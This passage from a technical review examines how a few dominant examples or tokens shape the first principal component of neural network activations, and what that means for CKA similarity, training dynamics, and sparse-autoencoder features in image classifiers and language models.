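A few examples can just as easily lower the score. Two identical layers have a score of 1, but displacing 1% of the examples in only one of them lowers it to about 0.10. In both cases, the other 99% of the examples keep the same arrangement, apart from the shift in the mean.

The CKA score still seems correct, because CKA measures how the whole set is arranged and the displaced examples really are far from the others. In ResNet-164, training itself displaced the blue images, and researchers noticed them because of the block. The error seems to lie in reading a score near 1 as a description of most of the examples. One can learn little about ordinary examples from a CKA score without also computing it with the dominant ones removed.

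Even then, CKA favours directions with high variance. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) gradually adjusted random data to raise its similarity to recordings of neurons in monkeys. On one set of recordings, CKA came close to its maximum although a classifier still couldn't extract the task information from the adjusted data as well as from the recordings. In a simpler test with two components, the data matched the smaller component only at very high CKA scores. With angular Procrustes, a measure based on the best rotation of one dataset onto the other, the data matched it at much lower scores.

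Normalised Bures similarity, the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, weights components by their variance, whereas CKA weights them by the square of their variance. For the two layers with a 90% PC1 share, identical PC1 lists and unrelated smaller components, CKA is 0.9999, but normalised Bures similarity is 0.90, which reflects the unrelated tenth of the variance. This helps much less with language models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance. Two layers with that share and the same PC1 list would score at least 0.999 on this measure too, however different the rest of their activations were.

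## When does the dominance arise in training, and why does it differ between runs?

Networks develop a dominant first principal component (PC1) during training, usually very early. PC1's share of the variance is 4% to 5% in untrained copies of Pythia-160M but exceeds 90% in several middle layers of the trained model. In a large image classifier, PC1 can account for most of the variance after about 30 training steps, but the images that dominate it keep changing for much of training and differ between runs.

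### Size relative to data

In image classifiers, the effect depends on how large the network is relative to its training data. Nguyen and colleagues showed this in 2020 by training the same architectures on fewer images. Networks too narrow or too shallow to develop a block structure on the full dataset developed one on a subset of it.

Task difficulty seems to matter too. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but the effect needs a deeper network on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. The effect may depend on how much capacity a network has left after learning the task, rather than on the number of parameters per image.

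Language models don't fit this pattern. Pythia-160M was trained on about 300 billion tokens, nearly 2,000 per parameter, and still has a dominant PC1, so excess capacity can't be the general cause.

Model size does affect how large the largest activations become. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. It was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B. But larger models have more coordinates, so an ordinary token's activation vector is longer relative to its median entry. If ordinary activations follow a bell curve, the largest activation is about 5 times the length of an ordinary vector in the smallest model, 35 times in Pythia-1.4B and 30 times in Pythia-12B. By this rough measure, dominance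 stops growing beyond some model size, which fits the PC1 shares of about 96% that Delisle and Tan found in both Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B.

### Early dominance by changing images

Nguyen and colleagues measured PC1's share in every layer of a ResNet-110 over its first 100 training steps. PC1 began to explain most of the variance at around step 30. By then, at 128 images per step, the network had seen fewer than 4,000 images, or 8% of one epoch (a full pass through the training data). Training lasted 300 epochs, or about 117,000 steps.

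A high share of the variance doesn't prove that a few images dominate the first component, and the paper doesn't report the projections at step 30. The early component could reflect something that varies smoothly across all images, such as brightness. The evidence about particular images comes from later checkpoints. The map of similarity between layers already had some structure after one epoch and changed little after epoch 20, but the images with the largest projections kept changing long after that. Layers in the block also differed substantially from the same layers in the final network, especially during the first half of training.

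Dominance can change late in training. In a ResNet-164, one image that dominated at the end of training had a small projection and activation norm at initialisation, and both dropped again at epochs 120 and 240. By epoch 240, the learning rate had fallen to roughly a tenth of its initial value. In a wide network, an image that dominated at the end had only a small projection before about epoch 90. Different images can therefore dominate the same layers while those layers remain similar to one another.

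Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, found much earlier stability in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. They projected activations from every epoch onto the principal directions of the final network. The directions with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch, while those with less variance took much longer.

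Part of the difference comes from measuring time in epochs, since an ImageNet epoch contains about 26 times as many images as a CIFAR-10 epoch. But that can't explain a change at epoch 240. A more likely reason is that the leading directions in the ResNet-50 describe differences among images in general, though Chen and Bonner didn't report whether a few images dominated them.

### Steadier growth in language models

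In Pythia 410M, the dominant direction appears near step 1,000 of 143,000. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the norm of the BOS token rises at about that step, while the entropy falls and attention sinks appear. All three effects last for the rest of training.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues followed the largest activations in more detail, using up to 154 checkpoints per model and averaging over ten texts. They found no massive activations at initialisation. In the middle layers, the ratio of the largest activation to the median rose roughly with the logarithm of the training step and was still rising when training ended. In the first few layers and the last one or two, the ratio typically peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. In Pythia 1B, for example, the ratio rose throughout training in layers 4 to 15 but peaked early in layers 1, 2, 3 and 16.

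They fitted both patterns with one curve,

$$f(t) = A e^{-\lambda x}\log x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0,$$

where $t$ is the training step and the other five letters are constants chosen separately for each layer. If $\lambda = 0$, the curve is purely logarithmic, while a larger $\lambda$ makes it peak and decline. The average $R^2$ was 0.984 across 188 layers, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is a good description of the growth but not an explanation of it. A flexible curve should fit a smooth series well, and the researchers leave open why it has this form.

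They could also predict the curve's constants from a model's depth, width and number of attention heads. The predictions were accurate for the final level but only moderately accurate for the timing and size of the growth. All the models come from one family, so it is unclear how well this would work for other families.

PC1's share can level off long before the activations do. In the two-group model, the share is $x/(1+x)$, where $x$ is proportional to the square of the displacement. A final share of 96% corresponds to $x = 24$, so when the displacement is half its final size, $x$ is 6 and the share is already 86%.

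### Why two runs end up with different images

Nguyen and colleagues found that differences between runs emerge near the start of training, and they attribute these differences to both the starting weights and the order of the training images. Training several networks from the same starting weights, with only the image order changed, would separate their effects.

CIFAR-10 contains many blue backgrounds and many white ones, and both can cover much of an image. Nothing in a convolutional network's architecture favours either colour, so small random differences may decide which one dominates. Depth could then magnify those differences. If each of the 54 residual units in a standard ResNet-110 lengthened activations in one direction by 2% more than in another, the first direction would gain a factor of 2.9 in length and 8.5 in variance over the second. This calculation is only an illustration,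 and depth explains the effect less well in wide networks, which develop it with as few as 26 layers.

Runs differ mostly in the layers inside the block. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2020 that layers outside it often resembled the corresponding layers of other networks, even ones with different widths and depths, while layers inside it were unique to each network. One would expect this if the networks learn much the same features but a different background colour dominates PC1 in each.

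In language models, the architecture makes the first position different from the others regardless of the starting weights, so training can amplify that difference. This would explain why models from different companies, trained on different texts, all have massive activations at the first token, even though the other tokens with massive activations vary between models.

### Penalising PC1 during training

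To test whether large networks need a dominant PC1, Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that discourages one. At each training step, they flatten a layer's outputs for the current batch into a matrix with one row per image and centre its columns. Call the result $X_t$. Computing all its principal components at every step would be slow, so they store a single vector $u$ for the layer and update it once per step:

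$$v_t = X_t^\top X_t\,u_{t-1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \|v_t\|, \qquad u_t = v_t/\lambda_t.$$

This is one step of power iteration. Multiplying by $X_t^\top X_t$ stretches each principal direction in proportion to its variance, so repeated steps turn $u$ towards PC1. A single step per update can be enough because the network's weights change only slightly in between, which leaves $u$ close to the right direction. The value $\lambda_t$ then approximates the sum of squared projections on PC1, and dividing it by $\|X_t\|_F^2$, the sum of all squared entries of $X_t$, gives the PC1 share. The penalty is

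$$\alpha\,\max\!\left(\frac{\lambda_t}{\|X_t\|_F^2} - 0.2,\; 0\right),$$

so it is zero unless the estimated share exceeds 20%. They based this threshold on networks without a block structure, and chose the strength $\alpha$ from 0.1, 1 and 10. To save time, they applied the penalty only after ReLUs, starting from the network's second stage, because blocks usually form there.

An inaccurate $u$ makes the penalty too weak rather than too strong, because $\lambda_t$ can't exceed the true largest eigenvalue when $u$ has length one. The penalty also varies from batch to batch. If 1% of images are dominant, about 28% of batches of 128 contain none, and the penalty may be zero for those batches.

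The penalty eliminated the block structure and didn't reduce accuracy in any of the reported comparisons.

| Training data | Networks compared | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0.6 to 1.2 |

On all of CIFAR-10, the gains are barely larger than the uncertainty in the measurements.

The gains are larger where data are scarce or the task is harder, possibly because a dominant PC1 harms learning in those settings. But Nguyen and colleagues caution that the penalty may affect accuracy in other ways. For example, it applies to any direction with over 20% of the variance, including one that separates two large groups of images. The penalised networks also had an extra setting to tune, $\alpha$. The results are much better evidence that a dominant PC1 is unnecessary than that it is harmful.

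### Other changes that weaken the effect

Like colour augmentation, several common training methods weaken the effect. Shake-Shake regularisation, which combines parallel branches of a network in random proportions during training, eliminated the block structure at every network size that Nguyen and colleagues examined. Transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on other data, reduced it but left a block in the largest network. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 greatly reduced it, especially in deep networks, though the largest ones still had visible blocks.

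Transfer learning fits with the role of data, because the starting network has already learned from additional images. The effect of batch size is harder to explain, but batch normalisation may be the reason, since a single extreme image inflates a channel's standard deviation more in a small batch. Even if one image supplied all the variation in a channel, its average normalised value would be at most about 3.9 in a batch of 16, compared with 11.3 in a batch of 128. Small batches would then limit how far a rare image could stand out during training. This is a conjecture, and small batches also make the gradients noisier and mean more steps per epoch.

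Networks trained with Shake-Shake, transfer learning or the PC1 penalty were also more similar across runs. With transfer learning, this might be because the runs start from the same weights. The PC1 penalty doesn't give the runs shared weights, so its effect is better evidence that much of the usual disagreement between runs comes from the dominant component.

### Simple features and opposing groups

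Many studies have found that networks learn simple features before complex ones. This would explain why a background colour often dominates and why PC1 becomes large so early. It would also explain why runs differ, if several features are about equally simple. But it doesn't explain why only some networks have the effect. Small networks presumably favour simple features too, yet they don't develop a dominant PC1 on the full dataset. Something must also make the activations for one feature so much larger than the rest.

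Rosenfeld and Risteski offer a possible reason in their work on outliers with opposing signals. These are pairs of groups of examples that share a strong feature but need opposite changes to the network. For instance, strengthening the link from "sky" to "plane" lowers the loss on planes against a blue sky but raises it on birds against the same sky. Early in training, the network lacks the subtler features that separate planes from birds, so using the sky is the quickest way to lower the overall loss. Training therefore amplifies the sky feature, whereas it tends to suppress variation unrelated to the labels.

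They analyse a simple version with a two-layer linear network. A small fraction $p$ of the examples has an extra feature of squared length $\alpha/p$, where $\alpha$ is no longer the penalty strength. The feature points in one direction for half of these examples and in the opposite direction for the other half. The variance along it is $p \times \alpha/p = \alpha$, however rare the examples are. Ordinary features have a variance of 1 in each direction, so the rare examples determine PC1 of the inputs whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 1.

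Rosenfeld and Risteski prove that if the ordinary features predict the target strongly enough, the sharpness of the loss at the start of training lies between $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction in weight space where it curves most. In this model, $\alpha$ therefore determines both how strongly a few examples dominate the inputs' variance and how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. The theorem doesn't cover the hidden activations of a deep network.

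Gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Training often brings the sharpness up to this limit and keeps it there, a regime called the edge of stability. The weights then oscillate, and the loss on the opposing groups rises and falls in turn. Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that opposing groups cause this regime. They also found that the oscillation limits the large features. In one network trained at a normal learning rate, the feature norms of the opposing groups slowly declined once the oscillation began, but the norms kept growing when the learning rate was very small.

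This could help explain why dominant images change and settle only late in training. A high learning rate would repeatedly weaken whichever feature had grown largest, and one group could stay dominant as the learning rate fell. This connection is also conjecture, since they didn't measure PC1 in the hidden layers. Comparing PC1 and its dominant images across learning rates would test it directly.

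### Do the outliers need a shared direction?

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They moved 50 of the images far from the centre of their class, all along the line between the two class centres. The loss gradients for these images became closely aligned with the sharpest direction of the loss. When they instead moved the images equally far in random directions, the group's influence on the curvature fell by a factor of about ten. Outliers also need a shared direction to dominate PC1.

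The influence of the displaced images was also temporary. Once training reached the edge of stability, the loss on them fell, and the sharpest direction turned towards images near the boundary between the classes. Halving the learning rate delayed this change. The closest link in this work between outliers in the data and large activations came from a separate controlled setting, where displaced examples with a shared direction coincided with neurons that were rarely active but produced large values.

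There is also some evidence from the original images, without artificial outliers. At the edge of stability, images farther from their class centre tended to have gradients more closely aligned with the sharpest direction, with a rank correlation of 0.39, compared with −0.11 earlier in training. The experiments mainly used small networks and full-batch gradient descent, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew. Kwag and colleagues also note that in convolutional networks, pixel distance can be a poor guide to which group dominates.

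Opposing groups can't be the whole explanation. Rosenfeld and Risteski found them even in small networks fitted to one-dimensional curves, whereas a dominant PC1 appears only when an image network is large relative to its data. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) instead attributes the rise in sharpness to growing alignment between layers. As training proceeds, more of one layer's output falls along the directions that the next layer amplifies most. The two accounts are compatible, since alignment could amplify whatever feature an opposing group had made prominent. Alignment might also explain why depth matters, but this too is untested for PC1.

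For language models, the better-supported explanation is that attention heads need a way to switch off, and massive activations at the first token provide one. Rosenfeld and Risteski also found opposing groups in text, such as passages in which either "the" or a line break follows a colon. But these groups depend on what the text contains, so they don't easily explain why the first token dominates almost regardless of what it is.

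## What can be read from a component that a few examples dominate?

People often interpret a principal component by looking at the examples at its two ends, naming what separates them, and treating that difference as a main feature of the layer. When a few examples dominate PC1, the name may describe only those examples.

### Naming the ends of a component

Dey and colleagues used a version of this procedure. They placed points at equal intervals between the smallest and largest projections on a component, generated an image for each point, and described what changed across the images. They warn that such descriptions are subjective and that people tend to notice the changes they already expect. PCA can also miss attributes. In a set of artificial filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase, it recovered frequency and phase but not angle, possibly because the components must be perpendicular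 to each other.

In the ResNet-164 whose dominant images have blue backgrounds, the experiments with solid colours support labelling PC1 "blue background". But calling this the layer's main feature would be misleading, because it doesn't follow that the layer arranges images in general by how blue they are. In the two-group model with 768 neurons and 1% of images displaced by ten times the typical noise length, PC1 holds 50% of the variance among all images but only 1/768 (0.13%) of the variance among ordinary ones.

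The other end of the component is misleading too. In the fossil teeth, the two ends were large and small, so each helped to explain the other. Here, the other end contains nearly all the images, and they may have nothing in common except that they aren't in the blue group. Equally spaced points would make this hard to see. With 32 points in the same model, about 30 would fall in the gap between the two peaks, where there are no real images. The generated pictures could still show a smooth change from one end to the other. (There is no evidence that the components Dey and colleagues studied have such a gap.)

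In a network from another training run, the images at the extremes of the first component had white backgrounds, so the task doesn't require a network to emphasise blue. A more accurate, though much narrower, label would be "one of the few blue-background images that this network responds to unusually strongly".

### Artefact, property of the data, or machinery?

A PC1 dominated by a few examples has at least three possible interpretations: a statistical artefact to remove, a real but simple property of the data, or part of how the network computes its output. These interpretations are compatible because they concern different questions.

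The case for calling PC1 an artefact is strongest when the aim is to describe ordinary examples, because its share of the variance falls sharply without the dominant ones. But the network's activations for the dominant examples really are large, so the artefact is in the summary rather than in the network.

For image networks, the evidence best supports reading PC1 as a property of the data, because filling an image with the right colour produces large activations. In language models, PC1 reflects little about the text. Delisle and Tan found that in Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between a token's coordinate along PC1 and its activation norm is over 0.999. They also trained simple classifiers on averaged activations to recognise sentiment, news topic and emotion. Averaged over four tasks and eight models, accuracy was about 84% whether or not PC1 was removed, and 39% with PC1 alone. Guessing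 would give about 35% if all classes were equally common.

The machinery interpretation fits transformers best, since replacing the coordinate along PC1 with its mean greatly raises the loss in several models. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that outliers work with normalisation to rescale the other values and contribute little meaning themselves. Clipping the outliers while keeping normalisation harmed performance. Removing normalisation eliminated the outliers but made training less stable. Qiu also reports that learned parameters or explicit gates can take over the rescaling. This account covers coordinates that are large at many tokens as well as the few tokens that act as attention sinks, so not all of it concerns dominant examples.

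PC1 can also resemble the average activation. Wang, Dong and Shang (*“Average” Approximates “First Principal Component”?*, 2021) found that the average of a language model's representations points in almost the same direction as their first principal component, even before training. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan measured a cosine of 0.95 between the two. The two-group model predicts this alignment when a few outliers pull the mean away from the origin. But untrained models have no massive activations, so the alignment must have a different cause in them. Alignment alone is therefore not evidence that a few examples dominate PC1.

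### The case for principal components

Principal components can still be useful for interpretation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares them with single neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier. A fairly small number of components accounts for much of the activation variance, and people in a user study found the most important components easier to interpret than the most important neurons. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components also reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

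The accuracy result follows partly from how PCA works, because the leading components always capture at least as much variance as the same number of neurons. The user study is better evidence that the components are meaningful. It supports using many components in place of many neurons, which is compatible with PC1 being a poor summary in some layers of other networks.

A more general objection is that activations reflect the data as well as the model. If a layer only rotates its input, its PC1 is the input's PC1, rotated, with the same share of the variance and the same dominant examples. Someone who studied this layer alone could describe that component in detail without learning anything about what the network computes.

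Comparing networks on the same data helps separate the influence of the data from that of the network. The blue and white groups appeared in networks that received identical test images, so the pixels alone can't explain which group dominates. The untrained copies of Pythia-160M show that dominance also depends on what the network has learned, even if the examples share a simple property. Later layers may still make little use of that property.

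### Is variance a guide to importance?

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether equally important features take up equal variance. They trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more variance in the last hidden layer.

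In a plot of the top two principal components, the examples formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature didn't rise until they kept at least four components. Someone looking at the plot would conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

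The hard feature, which had low variance, also affected the output. Lampinen and colleagues shifted activations along each feature's direction and could flip the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because its two values were closer together. A direction with little variance can therefore affect the output as much as one with a lot.

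The order of learning caused part of the imbalance, since training the hard feature first reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. A background colour could therefore plausibly account for more variance than its usefulness justifies.

However, simple features don't always take up the most variance. In one set of images, networks without residual connections emphasised an object's colour, while ResNets emphasised its shape, even though both learned colour more easily. In images with several objects, both types of network emphasised colour and texture. Rarer features also tended to take up less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. This is partly arithmetic, because for the same displacement, a feature present in 10% of examples has 36% of the variance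 of one present in half of them. A small group therefore needs a much larger displacement to dominate. A preference for simple features may help to explain which images dominate, but not why their activations become so large.

There is no simple rule for language models either. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coordinate along the *second* principal component with its mean, the loss rose by 0.29 nats in GPT-2 but fell by 0.09 in Gemma-2-9B.

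### Sparse autoencoders and their most important features

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may inherit this bias towards high variance. An SAE approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a direction of length one, called a feature, and $z_j$ is that feature's activation for the example. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping most of the $z_j$ at zero. The hope is that each feature will correspond to something meaningful, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

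Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each SAE had four times as many features as the layer had coordinates, which gave 3,072 features for GPT-2. The SAEs used the TopK design, which keeps at most the 64 largest feature activations per token. For most models, Delisle and Tan trained five SAEs on the same data, changing only the random seed.

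They measured a feature's importance by how much the language model's loss increased when they set that feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared with another run if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some feature in the other run was at least 0.7. One would expect important features to be shared more often than others, since the model should determine them more strongly.

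In GPT-2, by contrast, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of features shared between runs for nine of the models. Its last column is for SAEs trained without PC1, which are discussed below.

| Model | PC1 share | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
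| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49% | 13% | 83% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47% | 47.5% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

In the tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 38% for the top 50 features and 56% for all features. The problem therefore appears only in the seven models where PC1 holds at least 93% of the variance. It also affects only the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, the rate rises to 46% for the top 150 features and 60% for the top 300. But this is where it does the most harm, because researchers usually select features from the top.

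The dominant tokens are clearly involved. In a separate experiment with ten GPT-2 SAEs, excluding each text's first position from the importance calculation raised the top-50 rate from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

### Why many sets of features can rebuild one direction

A feature that points along PC1 can rebuild the PC1 part of an activation by itself, but so can several features whose other parts cancel. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. Take two features tilted by an angle $\theta$ to either side of $v$:

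$$d_+ = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u.$$

For a positive number $a$, the features rebuild $a v$ when each has an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, because the $u$ parts cancel and the $v$ parts add up to $a v$. If $\theta$ is 60°, both activations are $a$.

This calculation does not determine $u$, and a layer with 768 coordinates has 767 mutually perpendicular choices for it. If another run uses a different one of these directions, $u'$, the cosine between its features and those of the first run is $\cos^2\theta$, or 0.25 at 60°. That is below the 0.7 needed for a match, even though both runs rebuild PC1 perfectly. TopK limits how many features can be active but not how large their activations are, so it does not favor a single aligned feature.

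Delisle and Tan measured each feature's squared cosine with PC1 and found that features below 0.01 recurred at about the usual rate for the dictionary. Features with intermediate values, which they call tiles, recurred at most 2.6% of the time. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, roughly 1% of its active features. Five of the ten dictionaries also had one or two features closely aligned with PC1, and these recurred in every run.

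The same geometry explains why tiles appear so important. Removing one feature of the 60° pair leaves a vector of length $0.87a$ along $u$, a direction in which the original activation had no component. For a massive token, $a$ is much larger than an ordinary activation, so this vector can be very disruptive. To check this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature that was perpendicular to PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature, even though it left the PC1 reconstruction intact.

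Most of a tile's apparent importance therefore comes from how the SAE happened to split up PC1. But PC1 itself matters. In Qwen, deleting all the top 50 features at once raised the loss by 5.7 nats. Deleting only their PC1 parts raised it by 4.4 nats, while deleting only the parts perpendicular to PC1 raised it by 2.0.

The result also depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan replaced each non-zero feature activation with another positive value of the same feature, instead of with zero, the top-50 rate rose to 83% in GPT-2 but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. So in some models, much of the instability arises because zero is a very unusual value for a tile at a massive token.

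### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

PC1 also distorts the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy, the fraction of activation variance that it explains. Let $V$ be the total variance, and split it into $V_1$ along PC1 and $V_\perp$ in all other directions, which is the content variance. The squared error $E$ splits in the same way into $E_1$ and $E_\perp$, because the two parts are at right angles. With $w_1 = V_1/V$ as the PC1 share,

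$$\frac{E}{V} = w_1\frac{E_1}{V_1} + (1-w_1)\frac{E_\perp}{V_\perp}.$$

The left side is the unexplained fraction that researchers usually report, and $E_\perp/V_\perp$ is the unexplained fraction of the content variance. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the term with $E_1$ is negligible and

$$\frac{E_\perp/V_\perp}{E/V} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

The reported figure understates the content error by a factor of 10 if PC1 holds 90% of the variance, and by a factor of 1,000 if it holds 99.9%. Delisle and Tan found this approximation accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models they checked.

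| Model | Unexplained, all variance | Unexplained, content variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance, the most among the nine models, but they also miss the most content variance, 33.0%. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1, and did so exactly, would score 99.89%. What the Qwen SAEs capture of the rest of the activation therefore adds less than 0.1 percentage points to their score.

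The SAEs still reconstruct content much better than PCA does. PC1 plus 64 other principal components, chosen separately for each token, left 36% of GPT-2's content variance unexplained, compared with 14% for the SAE. The choice of data also matters. For most of the public SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested, the factor was close to 1 because of how the SAEs' makers had normalised or filtered the activations. It was about 2 for the median SAE in Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection.

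### What a magnitude penalty changes

If TopK leaves too much freedom, penalising large feature activations should reduce it. Rebuilding $a v$ takes a total activation of $a$ with one aligned feature and $a/\cos\theta$ with the tilted pair, which is $2a$ at 60°. In general, the sum of the $z_j$ is at least the length of the vector they rebuild, with equality only if every active feature points in that vector's direction.

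Delisle and Tan added the penalty $\beta\sum_j z_j$ to the training loss for GPT-2. With $\beta = 0.3$, the percentage of top-50 features shared between runs rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. For an older SAE design that penalises activations in the same way, the percentage was at least 95% in all eight models tested.

With the penalty, the number of features with intermediate alignment rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and 72% of them recurred, up from 3%. They still made up 73% of the top 50. This doesn't quite fit the simple explanation, because the tiles should disappear if the penalty only favoured an aligned feature. The penalty seems to make different runs settle on similar sets of features, possibly because it also restricts how they rebuild the content.

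It is also sensitive to the training setup. The experiment with ten GPT-2 SAEs limited the size of each gradient step, and there the same $\beta$ left only about 53 features active and the SAE reconstructed none of the content variance. Initializing one feature along PC1 tested the explanation more directly. It reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised the top-50 rate from 5.5% to 68%, but the unexplained content variance rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

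### Training without PC1

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan propose removing PC1 from the activations before training the SAE. If $v$ is the PC1 direction and $x$ a centred activation, the SAE learns to rebuild $x - (v \cdot x)v$. They then add $(v \cdot x)v$ back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model, which still needs that component for its attention sinks.

This raised the top-50 rate in every model, as the last column of the earlier table shows, and reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen and 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. The increase in Qwen's loss from substituting the SAE's output for the original activations was 44% smaller than with a standard SAE. The new method stores one extra number per token, the PC1 coordinate, but this doesn't explain Qwen's gain, because 99.4% of the reduction in content error remained when the method used one feature fewer to compensate.

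The gain in Qwen probably comes from freeing features for other uses. On massive tokens, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active features are noticeably aligned with PC1. Such features are rarely active on ordinary tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but in Qwen they make up about 27 of the 64 active features on those tokens.

Much of the improvement in the top 50 doesn't require retraining. When Delisle and Tan excluded features with a squared PC1 cosine of 0.01 or more from the standard SAEs' rankings, the rates were 77.5% to 96%. The features that recur were evidently already in the dictionary, ranked below the tiles.

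An experiment on grammar gave a similar result. The researchers picked five features from the top 50 and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% with the standard ranking to 32% when they excluded PC1-aligned features and 37.5% when they trained without PC1. The two methods reached 9% and 7% in GPT-2, and 4% and 2% in Qwen. Both rates were 0% in Pythia-160M.

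Removing PC1 doesn't solve the wider problem of features that differ between runs. Among all features, the rate is still only 44% to 68%, and in GPT-2 it fell slightly, from 47% to 44%. Classifiers using 20 features did no better on average, and their results changed by less than one percentage point in every model. In the vision transformer DINOv2-base, the unexplained content variance fell only from 34.3% to 33.3%, and the percentage of features shared between runs dropped from 29% to 17%.

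The effect on interpretability was mixed. One language model wrote a description of each top feature, and another used it to predict where the feature was active. The predictions improved for GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models but worsened for Llama-3.1-8B, where the score fell from about 0.83 to 0.74 (0.5 is chance). Llama's PC1-aligned features are active almost only at the BOS token, so they may be easy to describe ("active at the start of the text"). A high score doesn't mean that a feature is important or reproducible.

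### Are these features bugs?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied SAE features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which some researchers had considered a by-product of training. In a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the directions these features span and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features had much less effect.

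Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Feature activations can't be negative, so covering both directions along a line takes two features. Some pairs track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph. Others affect the model's confidence in its next-token prediction, even though they lie in directions with little direct influence on which token it predicts. One pair reconstructs most of PC1. The researchers couldn't readily interpret this pair, and it remained when they changed the SAE's size or sparsity. They explained fewer than half of the dense features.

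The two studies are compatible. The removal experiment shows that the directions are present in the activations, but not that the individual features are the model's own units. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that the features may span the right space without aligning with the true directions inside it. Delisle and Tan found something similar for PC1, which is well defined even when the features that reconstruct it are arbitrary. Gemma-2-2B is also one of the models where the top features recur, and Delisle and Tan's dictionary for it contained two features closely aligned with PC1.

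The two studies may not concern the same PC1. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, an earlier Google collection. When Delisle and Tan evaluated that collection without the special tokens at the start and end of a text, the factor $1/(1-w_1)$ was about 1.25 at layer 12 of the 2B model and 1.04 to 1.06 at layers 6 and 22. This implies that PC1's share was only about 20% at layer 12 and 4% to 5% at the other two layers. A feature active on over a tenth of tokens can't mainly represent a massive token that occurs once per text, so the pair that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found probably describes ordinary variation between tokens.

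### Concept directions from PCA

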